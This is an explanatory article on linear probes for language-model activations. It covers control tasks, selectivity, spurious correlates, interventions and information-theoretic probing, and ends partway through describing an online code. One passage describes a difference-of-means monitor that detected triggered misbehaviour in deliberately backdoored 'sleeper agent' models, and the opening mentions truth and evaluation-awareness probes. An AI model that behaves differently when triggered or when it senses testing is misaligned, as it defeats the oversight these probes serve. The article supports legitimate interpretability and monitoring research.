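# Controls for linear probes: telling what can be read from a model from what the model uses

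## What a linear probe measures and what its accuracy leaves open

A linear probe is a simple statistical model, usually a linear classifier or a linear regression, that researchers fit to the internal activations of a trained neural network to predict some variable, such as a word's part of speech, the position on a game board, or the truth of a sentence. The network stays frozen. If the probe predicts the variable well on held-out examples, the variable is readable at that point in the network. Researchers have often wanted to conclude much more, and in most of the literature on controls for probes they argue about how much more they can conclude and which checks they need to do first.

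*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015 studies that predicted grammatical properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represented words in earlier language systems. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the idea to image networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a building without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured. Alain and Bengio wanted only to know how well a linear classifier could separate the image classes at each depth. Researchers now use probes to make claims about truthfulness in current language models, and about evaluation awareness, a model's internal distinction between being tested and being in ordinary use. A mistaken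 claim could lead a developer to rely on a lie detector that detects something else, or to misjudge how well a safety test predicts ordinary behaviour.

### From a prompt to a grid of vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-3, to take the example of Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, cuts "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Each token gets a vector of $d$ numbers, and $d$ stays the same all the way through the model: 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, 5,120 in the 13-billion one. The layers then update these vectors by addition. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

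$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector on its own. The running sum is the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

A ten-token prompt in a 40-layer model produces 400 vectors, one for each token after each layer, and a probe usually receives just one of them. The choice of vector matters a great deal because a token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", the vector over "Chicago" cannot depend on the country that comes later, while the vector over the full stop can depend on the whole sentence.

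### Building a probe for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built probes of this kind. They generated simple statements from templates ("The city of [city] is in [country].") and labelled each one true or false. They ran every statement through LLaMA-2-13B and saved the residual stream at layer 15 over the closing punctuation mark. They chose this location because swapping activations there between prompts changed the model's answers. Then they fitted a probe to a random 80% of the statements and kept the other 20% for testing.

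The usual way to fit the probe is logistic regression. The probe computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ from the activation $x$, squashes it into a probability between 0 and 1, and an optimiser adjusts the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ until the true statements get high probabilities and the false ones low. A cheaper way needs no optimiser. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

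$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

This is the difference-of-means direction, and it can point somewhere different from the logistic regression weights. Suppose that activations have two dimensions, that truth contributes $t = \pm 1$ along the first axis, and that an unrelated feature contributes an amount $f$, anywhere from −3 to 3, along the diagonal, so that $x = (t+f,\, f)$. The weights $(1, -1)$ cancel $f$ and return $t$ exactly, and logistic regression moves towards them. The difference of means points along the first axis, because $f$ averages out. It classifies correctly only two times in three, but it is the direction along which truth enters the activation. Marks and Tegmark describe this geometry in general form and give a correction, multiplying by the inverse of the covariance within each class, that restores the accuracy on data like the training data. With this correction, the method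 amounts to linear discriminant analysis, a classifier from the 1930s.

Accuracy on the held-out statements is the simplest score, but many papers instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ordering gives 1, and ordering every pair backwards gives 0. AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient but can sometimes make a probe look better than it is. If a new set of statements shifts all scores upwards by the same amount, a probe can call every statement true and drop to 50% accuracy on a balanced set, while its AUROC stays at 1.

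### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many of the $2^N$ ways of labelling $N$ points a flat boundary can separate. For points in general position in $d$ dimensions, meaning that no $d+1$ of them lie on one hyperplane, the number is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

For $N \le d+1$, this count equals $2^N$, so every possible labelling is separable. This is because the probe has $d$ weights and a bias, and requiring a chosen score at each of $d+1$ points gives $d+1$ equations in $d+1$ unknowns. With 4,096 dimensions, someone could label 4,097 prompts by tossing a coin and still find a linear probe that classifies them all correctly. At 8,194 prompts, half of all labellings are still separable. The fraction falls abruptly around that point, from more than 99.9% at 7,900 prompts to less than one in 2,000 at 8,500.

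Probing datasets are often far smaller than this. Marks and Tegmark's set of number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") has 1,980 statements, 1,584 of them for training, while the activations have 5,120 dimensions. Real activations do not quite fit the theorem's assumptions, since they concentrate in fewer directions than the space has dimensions, and researchers usually add a penalty that keeps the weights small and the fit imperfect. Neither fact makes a training score trustworthy. In a more extreme case, the early layers of one of Alain and Bengio's image networks had a few million features, and they cautioned that a probe able to fit random labels would make the measurement meaningless.

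Held-out data fixes this particular problem. A probe fitted to coin-toss labels will score about 50% on new statements, however well it did on the old ones. But a random split protects only against memorising individual statements. It gives no protection against anything that the training and test statements have in common, such as a template, a vocabulary or a habit of the person who wrote them. (Control tasks, which give words random labels that a probe can only memorise, catch one leak of this sort.)

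### Four claims behind one number

Suppose the truth probe scores 95% on held-out statements. Belinkov observes that researchers have taken such results as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these terms, and sometimes as evidence of how the model does its task. Researchers could use the score to support at least four different claims, which need different evidence.

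- *Truth is readable from the activations.* A held-out score above a baseline bears on this, the baseline being, for instance, the commoner label or a probe fitted to shuffled labels.
- *The activations make truth easier to read than the input does.* This needs the same score for something simpler, such as the raw text or the activations of an untrained network.
- *The probe reads truth and not something correlated with it.* This needs test statements on which truth and the correlate disagree.
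- *The model uses truth.* This needs an intervention: change the representation of truth, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output changes.

Being able to read information from a model is useful even without knowing whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a monitor that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The monitor was built from a difference of means over a handful of contrasting prompts, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. It detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. That is enough for someone who only wants to detect the behaviour, as long as the monitor keeps working on the inputs that matter.

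Probe accuracy alone does not show that a model has worked something out. A transformer's activations are a function of its prompt, so they cannot hold more information about any variable than the prompt does. The network can, however, make that information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal printout of the image file. The printout contains the same information, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from it.

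How much a network has added depends on the comparison. A network that has learned nothing can do surprisingly well, though Millière and many others treat high probe accuracy as a suggestion that a model's learned representations encode the property. In Alain and Bengio's experiment on handwritten digits, the random features of an untrained network cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found the same for language in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They froze an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, at its random starting weights and trained classifiers on its activations to predict grammatical tags. The untrained network came within 3 percentage points of their best trained model on parts of speech and within 8 on a much finer set of 1,327 tags. When they cut the classifiers' training data to 1%, it did worse than every trained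 network, and worse even than simply giving each word its most common tag.

Their explanation was that random weights scramble the sentence without destroying the information in it, so a classifier with enough data can recover the neighbouring words and memorise which tags go with them. To test this, they trained classifiers to name a neighbouring word from an activation, and the untrained network beat all the trained ones. The classifiers in this study had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and could memorise more than a linear probe can, so the exact gaps may not carry over. Linear probes still need the baseline, because an accuracy of 95% shows a much larger effect of training if random weights give 60% than if they give 92%.

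A probe can also be compared with a classifier trained on the raw text, and for truth probes the result varies widely between datasets. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers only on short runs of characters and words from Marks and Tegmark's statements. On most of the datasets they did no better than chance, as expected, since the spelling of "Chicago" doesn't indicate that it is in the United States. On the number comparisons they scored 0.97 to 0.99. A sentence of the form "x is larger than y" is probably true if it begins with "ninety", and a classifier can learn that without comparing the numbers. A truth probe with 99% accuracy on those statements may still be reading something the model computed, but the score can't show this, because classifiers that see only the text score about as high. But the two can differ widely when they are tested on a different dataset from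 the one they were trained on. Text classifiers trained on number comparisons scored 0.49 on Spanish translations, while the published probes had scored 0.97.

A probe that beats a text baseline may still be detecting a correlate of truth. In true statements about cities, the city and the country belong together, so a probe for "these two words are closely associated" would look just like a probe for truth. Negated statements can distinguish the two, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but its words are still closely associated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they ranked almost all the false statements as more likely to be true than the true ones,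 as a probe for association would. The probes in the middle layers carried over well to negation. A correlate can evidently dominate at one depth and not at another in the same model, and held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the difference.

The problem persists in larger and newer models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis (2026)* tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B that all scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. However, a probe trained on one form of lying, in which the expected answer is inverted, had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on statements covering other types of truth. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one of them, so the model may well have a general truth direction that the narrower probes missed. Even so, training data cannot rule out every other explanation for a probe's accuracy, however varied the data is. Marks and Tegmark concede that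 their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses the variable the probe reads, and readable variables sometimes go unused. Marks and Tegmark tested use by adding the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and checking whether the model then called them true. They scaled the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. With probes trained on city statements and tested on Spanish translations, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model and the difference of means scored 0.77, although both probes classified the translations about equally well. The two-dimensional example shows how that can happen. Adding $(2, 0)$ to a false statement's activation makes it exactly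 the activation of a true one. Pushing the activation along $(1, -1)$ until the probe classifies it as true also changes $f$, and the result may not resemble the activation of any statement the model has processed.

In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap almost closed, at 0.55 against 0.58, and logistic regression did better at the reverse change, from true to false. Difference of means is therefore a sensible first choice for an intervention, but it isn't reliably better. The oddest result came from probes trained on text that was neither true nor false, only likely or unlikely. They classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, yet in the smaller model their difference-of-means direction scored 0.70 at turning false into true. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the choice of test statements explains this, since truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish translations. If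 they are right, the result of an intervention, like an accuracy score, can reflect a correlate of the property being studied rather than the property itself.

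## The case for control tasks

A probe that scores 97% at part-of-speech tagging may have found grammatical categories in a model's activations, or it may have only identified the word each activation belongs to and learned from the training labels that "the" is a determiner and "dog" a noun. Most words in new sentences also appear in the training data, so a probe that memorises word labels can do nearly as well on held-out text as one that finds grammatical categories. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising alone. They argued that a good probe is selective, meaning that it does well on the real task and badly on a task that it can only memorise. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, because a probe's results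 depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the activations it is given.

### A random label for every word

The control task for part-of-speech tagging uses the same sentences and the same 45 tags as the real one. For each distinct word in the vocabulary (a word type), the researcher draws one tag at random, following the frequencies of the tags in the real data so that common tags stay common. Every occurrence of the word then gets that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" happens to draw the tag for prepositions, "dog" is a preposition throughout the corpus. The researcher trains a second probe on these labels, with the same design and training procedure as the first, tests it on held-out sentences, and subtracts:

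$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Labels the probe memorises in training therefore help it on the test sentences, but it has to memorise each word's label separately, because one word's label gives no information about another's. The best possible score is the share of test occurrences whose word also appeared in training, plus whatever the probe gains by guessing on the rest.

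Hewitt and Liang built a second control for dependency edges, where the probe must identify the word that a given word grammatically depends on. In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked". The answer is a position in the sentence, and sentences differ in length, so a word can't have one fixed position as its label. Instead, they randomly assigned each word type one of three behaviours that work in a sentence of any length, with equal probability: attach to itself, attach to the first word of the sentence, or attach to the last. Again, the probe can only memorise which word has which behaviour.

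### What the controls showed on ELMo

The experiments used ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018 that transformers have long since replaced, so the numbers are history. These are the results on its first layer, in per cent, before any attempt to restrain the probes:

| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
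| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

(A bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words.) On parts of speech, the two probes are 0.1 points apart on the real task and more than 21 points apart on the control. The real scores alone give no reason to prefer one probe to the other. The linear probe also memorised. On the control task, it chose the right arbitrary tag, out of 45, for 71% of the words in sentences it had never seen.

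On dependency edges, the probe with a hidden layer learned the meaningless behaviours slightly better than it learned grammar. It also beat the bilinear probe by 3.3 points on the real task. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that a bilinear function can't extract some of ELMo's syntactic information. They didn't conclude that everyone should use linear probes. A researcher might reasonably choose the larger probe and then try to make it more selective.

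Dropout, which sets random parts of the input to zero during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it was unreliable. It raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 but lowered the one-hidden-layer tagging probe's from 4.5 to 4.1. Cutting that tagging probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, raising its selectivity to 16.6 while reducing accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Penalizing large weights also helped when the penalty was the right strength. Training on fewer sentences helped with part-of-speech tagging but hurt the dependency probes. Stopping training early did little for tagging.

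The extra capacity also showed up in the errors. The probe with a hidden layer often tagged singular proper nouns ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the larger probe was itself combining two separate features, "proper noun" and "looks plural", into one category.

The comparison of layers is the most interesting result and the hardest to interpret. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0, against 31.4 on the second). Control accuracy was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second, so word identity was easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the word embeddings. This may explain the first layer's small lead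 in accuracy. An untrained network came within 0.3 points of the second layer's accuracy, much as Zhang and Bowman had found, but its selectivity was only 20.6. The control task therefore suggests that training added more to the second layer than accuracy alone would indicate.

The control offers another explanation for the first layer's higher accuracy, but it doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech better. A layer can encode a word's identity without losing information about its part of speech. Hewitt and Liang left open which layer is better.

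### When no prompt occurs twice

Control tasks suit part-of-speech tagging because the same words recur in the training and test data. Most current studies take one vector from each prompt, and no prompt occurs twice. If a researcher gives each prompt its own random label, nothing the probe memorises in training can help it on the test prompts.

The expected score is easy to work out. Suppose that a fraction $p_k$ of the test prompts have label $k$ and that the probe predicts label $k$ for a fraction $q_k$ of them. The test labels are independent of the activations and of everything the probe learned, so its expected accuracy is

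$$\sum_{k} p_k\, q_k$$

With $K$ equally common labels, every $p_k$ is $1/K$ and the $q_k$ add up to 1, so the result is $1/K$ for every probe, even a very large one that fitted the random training labels perfectly. Selectivity is then accuracy minus chance. With two labels, as for a truth probe, any classifier with 95% accuracy has a selectivity of 45 points, however much it can memorise.

Published results show this pattern. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports probes for a three-way label on 13 language models, and a control with shuffled labels. Control accuracy averaged 0.332. It was 0.328 for both the smallest model (90 million parameters) and the largest (32 billion), although accuracy on the real labels was 0.69 and 0.90 respectively. The paper concludes that the probes depend on meaningful labels and do not simply separate arbitrary classes, but no probe could have separated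 arbitrary classes on held-out data. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assigns each question a random answer letter from A to D and treats a selectivity above 25 points as evidence that the result isn't an artefact of the type of probe. If the scores come from held-out questions, this only means that accuracy was above about 50%.

Two older results show that controls with the same name can measure different things. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) gave each word a random tag as the control. Their probe reached 96% accuracy on real parts of speech and 63% on the control, a selectivity of 33 points, so it had learned thousands of arbitrary labels and still did much better on the real ones. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes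 to predict whether two countries share a border, with randomly permuted labels as the control. Selectivity also averaged 33 points over six models, but control accuracy was between 49% and 52%, so the 33 points only show that accuracy on the real task, about 84%, was well above chance. Both studies used probes with a hidden layer, but only the first control indicates how much that layer could memorise.

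As the method has spread, people have tended to leave out the grouping by word. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", and say that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But if each input gets its own label, high selectivity indicates only that the probe predicts the property accurately.

Such a run still has some use. If a probe beats chance on held-out random labels, either some prompts appear in both the training and held-out sets or the code has a bug. Repeating the run many times also gives a label-permutation null, which helps judge whether a score could be luck. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), a study of image generators, states the condition explicitly, saying that held-out performance should stay at chance "if arbitrary targets do not generalize".

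In other studies, the controls should be at chance because the data leave no room for memorising. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes this argument for probes that count the letters in a word, and uses no control tasks. No test word occurs in training, so a probe can't succeed by remembering words. This seems right for whole words. The paper adds that multi-token words are especially safe because their combinations of tokens are new. That holds only if the individual tokens are new too, as the paper says they are. Otherwise, a linear probe could learn a letter count for each token and add them up.

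Both situations can arise within one study. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed twelve properties through the training of two small language models and measured all of them by selectivity. For the seven grammatical and semantic properties, training and test sentences share words, so a control probe can score highly by memorising them. For the five properties that concern the frequency of words and word sequences, no sequence in the test set occurs in training, so memorising sequences does not help the control probe. The paper explains this difference, which matters when comparing the two sets of curves, because subtracting the control probe's score removes the effect of memorising from the first set but removes very little from the second.

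### Random labels for groups

The remedy is to find a feature that recurs in both the training and the test data and assign one random label to each of its values. In a set of statements about cities, this feature could be the city or the sentence template. If a probe can learn arbitrary labels for thirty templates, and some templates produce true statements more often than others, part of its accuracy on truth may come from recognising templates. A researcher can also remove the problem by putting all the statements from each template in either the training or the test data. Accuracy on a template control then falls to chance.

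The border probes show why the choice of group matters. No pair of countries occurs twice, but each country occurs in many pairs. Iceland, for example, is an island with no land borders, so a probe could learn to output "no" for every pair that contains it without representing where any country is. Permuting the labels of the pairs destroys this regularity along with the geography, so that control can't detect whether a probe relies on it. Assigning each country a random label, and giving that label to every pair in which the country comes first, would show how well the probe can memorise countries.

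Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) designed their controls this way in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They studied two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 reasoning tasks. Each model answered each question twice, once with a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer) and once directly. For each token of the chain, they then replaced the last hidden state of the direct prompt with the hidden state at that token and had the model answer. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise, and used a linear probe to predict this label from the state alone.

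The probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.836 on LLaMA and 0.796 on Qwen. All the states from one question were in the same fold, so no probe was trained on any part of a chain on which it was tested. But the same positions recur across questions, and states early in a chain recover the answer more often than late ones. A probe could therefore estimate a state's position in the chain and predict the success rate for that position.

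Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to check this. For the *origin control*, they gave all states at the same position one random label, keeping the overall success rate the same. This is Hewitt and Liang's construction with positions in place of words, and a probe can solve it only by identifying each state's position in the chain. For the *within-position control*, they shuffled the real labels among the states at the same position. The tenth token, for example, keeps its true success rate, but the shuffle randomizes which questions recover there. A probe can do well on this control only by predicting each position's success rate.

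| Mean AUROC over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The probes can evidently read position to some extent, but on average this doesn't help them much with the real labels. The results vary, though. On a multi-step arithmetic task, LLaMA's real probe scored 0.879 and its within-position control about 0.70, so position alone is enough for a fairly high score there.

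Neither control can replace the other. The origin control measures how well a probe can learn arbitrary facts about positions, while the within-position control measures how much a probe can gain from the actual pattern of success along the chain. The within-position control can score higher than the origin control. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA's within-position control scored about 0.57 and its origin control about 0.55. This is probably because random labels change abruptly from one position to the next, whereas a real decline along the chain is smooth, so a probe can learn it from approximate information about position.

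Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control's, so it can make a weak probe look better than it is. Mehrafarin and Konstas report that within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the layers they focus on. For Qwen on the Causal Judgement task, it was 0.042. The real probe's AUROC was 0.524, barely above guessing, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across folds. The control probe scored about 0.48, which by chance was slightly worse than guessing, and that shortfall accounts for nearly half of the selectivity. Against the origin control, the same probe had a selectivity of −0.021. Papers that report selectivity should also report both scores.

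Mehrafarin and Konstas faced the problem of controls that can't generalise again when they tested each probe on tasks it wasn't trained on. The random labels for positions differ between tasks, so an origin control trained on one task must fail on the next. They noticed this and used only the within-position control for these tests. It scored 0.518 on LLaMA, against 0.663 for the real probes.

A control can also preserve a pattern by shuffling the existing labels instead of generating random ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes small networks trained on sequence problems, such as tracking whether a running count is odd or even. The control gives each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence, which preserves whatever is typical of each position. The control probes scored almost exactly what position alone would give. On one problem, they scored between 0.1747 and 0.1788,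 and the position baseline was 0.1771. Most of the real probes scored at or near 1.

### The objection from random weights

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, questioned whether a control task measures the probe at all. They compared two ordinary probes on GPT-2 with a new kind, which leaves the model frozen, puts a series of trainable vectors in front of the sentence, and reads the answer from the model's own prediction of the next token. They tested each on parts of speech and on a control with a random tag for each word. Then they reset all of GPT-2's weights to random values and repeated the experiment. Accuracies are in per cent:

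| Probe | Trained, real | Trained, control | Random, real | Random, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Two-layer network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three probes, at about 20 points against 24 and 41. On the random model, it learns almost nothing, since always answering with the most common tag would already give 12.58% accuracy. The random-model test therefore ranks it as the probe least able to learn the task on its own. To explain the contradiction, Li and colleagues re-examined the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task, because no representation could contain random labels. If that were true, control accuracy would be about the same whatever the model's weights. But it was lower on the random model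 for all three probes, falling from 74% to 8% for prompting, so the control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

They are right about this, and Hewitt and Liang invited the objection by writing that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". A defender can drop that claim and keep most of the method. The representation doesn't contain the random labels, but it does contain the word's identity, which the probe needs to look up the label. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. The ELMo results had already shown this, since the same kind of probe had a control accuracy of 71% on one layer and 65% on another.

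In those results, the untrained ELMo network had the highest control accuracy, about 76%, whereas resetting GPT-2 lowered control accuracy. This is probably because the untrained ELMo network still received ELMo's trained word embeddings, while Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, including its embeddings. In both cases, control accuracy seems to increase with how easily the probe can identify the word it has been given.

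This reading also makes the contradiction about prompting less serious. On the trained model, the prompting probe learned arbitrary tags with 74% accuracy, so memorising could account for a good part of its 94% on the real task. Its failure on random weights shows that it needs a working model, not that it can't memorise when it has one. Li and colleagues warn that the trainable vectors may learn the task on their own, and suggest that the vectors work by modifying the model's internal computations, which noise would disrupt. Selectivity therefore remains informative for choosing between probes on one fixed model.

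The subtraction gives sensible results even on the random model. All three selectivities fall to between 2 and 6 points, which suggests that a randomised GPT-2 provides very little information about parts of speech beyond the word itself. Prompting has the largest, at 5.48, but this is due to the label frequencies. The most common tag covers 12.58% of the real task and only 6.58% of the control, so a probe that ignores its input and always predicts the most common tag gets 6 points of selectivity. Hewitt and Liang draw the random tags from the real tag frequencies to keep that gap small.

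A defender of control tasks can't justify using selectivity to rank layers or models by how much they encode. If training makes words easier to identify but leaves the grammatical information unchanged, control accuracy rises and selectivity falls. Researchers who want such a ranking have turned to control functions and description length, which measure information instead of accuracy.

### Correlates and use

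The subtraction doesn't show that 71 of the linear probe's 97 points on ELMo came from memorising and 26 from grammar. Control accuracy measures how well a probe of this kind can do when memorising is the only way to succeed. When it is high, the real probe could also have relied on memorising, but it may have worked quite differently.

Low control accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because a control tests only for the shortcut it was designed to detect. On the number comparisons that Garg's classifiers could label from the text alone, a probe might read only the first number and do about as well as they did. If the control gave each statement a random label, the probe's selectivity would be close to the maximum of 50 points. Giving each first number a random label instead would show that the probe could use this shortcut. But researchers would think to run that control only if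 they already suspected the first number, and some correlates, such as how closely two words are associated, don't divide easily into groups that can each be given a random label.

The chain-of-thought probes may have a correlate of this kind in question difficulty. Each question supplies one state at a given position, so a probe that separates recovering from failed states there also separates questions. It might only be detecting easy questions, on which many states recover the answer. Both controls scramble the link between questions and labels, so such a probe would still appear selective. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this, since the control probe could then succeed only by predicting how often each question's states recover the answer.

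Selectivity also doesn't measure whether the model uses what the probe reads, because a control task changes the labels and leaves the model's computation alone. Mehrafarin and Konstas also intervened on the hidden states. For each question, they averaged the recovering states from its own chain, subtracted half the average of the failed ones, and turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. LLaMA's mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, although building these directions required knowing which states had produced the right answer. They then averaged the directions over all the questions in a task and applied that average to each question. Accuracy stayed at 46%, even though a single probe per task had separated the two kinds of state on the same tasks with a mean selectivity of 0.284. This is only indirect evidence about the probes, because the averaged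 direction isn't the probe's own. Conversely, the probe could hardly tell the states apart for Qwen on Causal Judgement, but the directions for individual questions still raised accuracy from 56% to 86%.

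## The case for measuring information instead of accuracy

Control tasks were meant to help researchers choose probes that memorise little. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued against restricting the probe. They saw a probe as a way to estimate how much information a model's activations carry about a label, so they recommended using the best probe available, however large, to get a good estimate.

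### A probe's score as a lower bound

Let $T$ be the label, say a word's part of speech, and $R$ the activation. The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the tags in the English text that Pimentel and colleagues used have 3.61 bits. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who makes the best possible use of the activation. Mutual information is the difference:

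$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, because that would take the true probability of every tag given every activation. A probe supplies its own probabilities $q$ instead. Its cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the average of $-\log_2 q$ for the correct tag, and it exceeds $H(T \mid R)$ by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, which is never negative. Therefore

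$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Sampling error aside, every probe underestimates the information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy comes closest. Deliberately weakening a probe therefore makes the estimate less accurate. Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy, since a probe can learn the task from the activations only if they contain the information. They also saw no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, because knowing that "dog" is a noun is part of knowing English.

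### Why training adds no information

Pimentel and colleagues themselves pointed out an awkward consequence of this view, that activations cannot hold more information than the text they come from. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because the network computes the activations $R$ from the sentence $S$, so $I(T;S) \ge I(T;R)$.

The reverse also holds if no two sentences produce the same activations. The activations then identify the sentence, and someone with unlimited computing power could recover it and predict the label from that. The two quantities are equal, so looking for extra grammatical information in the activations is pointless. (In models whose tokens attend only to earlier ones, the argument covers the text up to the token in question.)

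This argument doesn't depend on training. An untrained network almost certainly gives each sentence its own activations too, so it has as much information about grammar as a trained one. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that the same is true of a function that gives every sentence an arbitrary serial number.

Pimentel and colleagues proposed *control functions* to give their estimates a point of comparison. A control task changes the labels, whereas a control function $c$ changes the representation, usually by discarding something. Theirs replaced each activation with a fixed vector for the word, which removes the context. The gain is

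$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

Since $c(R)$ is computed from $R$, the true gain equals the conditional mutual information $I(T;R \mid c(R))$ and cannot be negative. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later argued that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent, provided the control is random.

The experiments used multilingual BERT, an early transformer from Google, and eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes of varying size and kept the one with the best validation score. The control was fastText, a set of word vectors that don't depend on context. Three of the results for parts of speech, in bits:

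| Language | Entropy of tags | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency labels, where context matters more, it always did better, but by at most 12% of the entropy.

The Turkish result would be impossible if the experiment measured information. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probe on BERT fell further short of its ideal than the probe on fastText did. Each estimate is a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. The experiment partly measured how hard it is to learn the tags from limited data. With perfect probes, the gain would be how much the rest of the sentence adds to what the word reveals about its tag, which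 is a fact about Turkish, not BERT. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing research should concentrate on ease of extraction, and left others to define it.

### Counting the cost of learning

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used the length of a message to measure how easily labels can be extracted from a model's activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.01 takes 6.6.

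They don't share a trained probe at the start, so they build one as they go. This is the online code:

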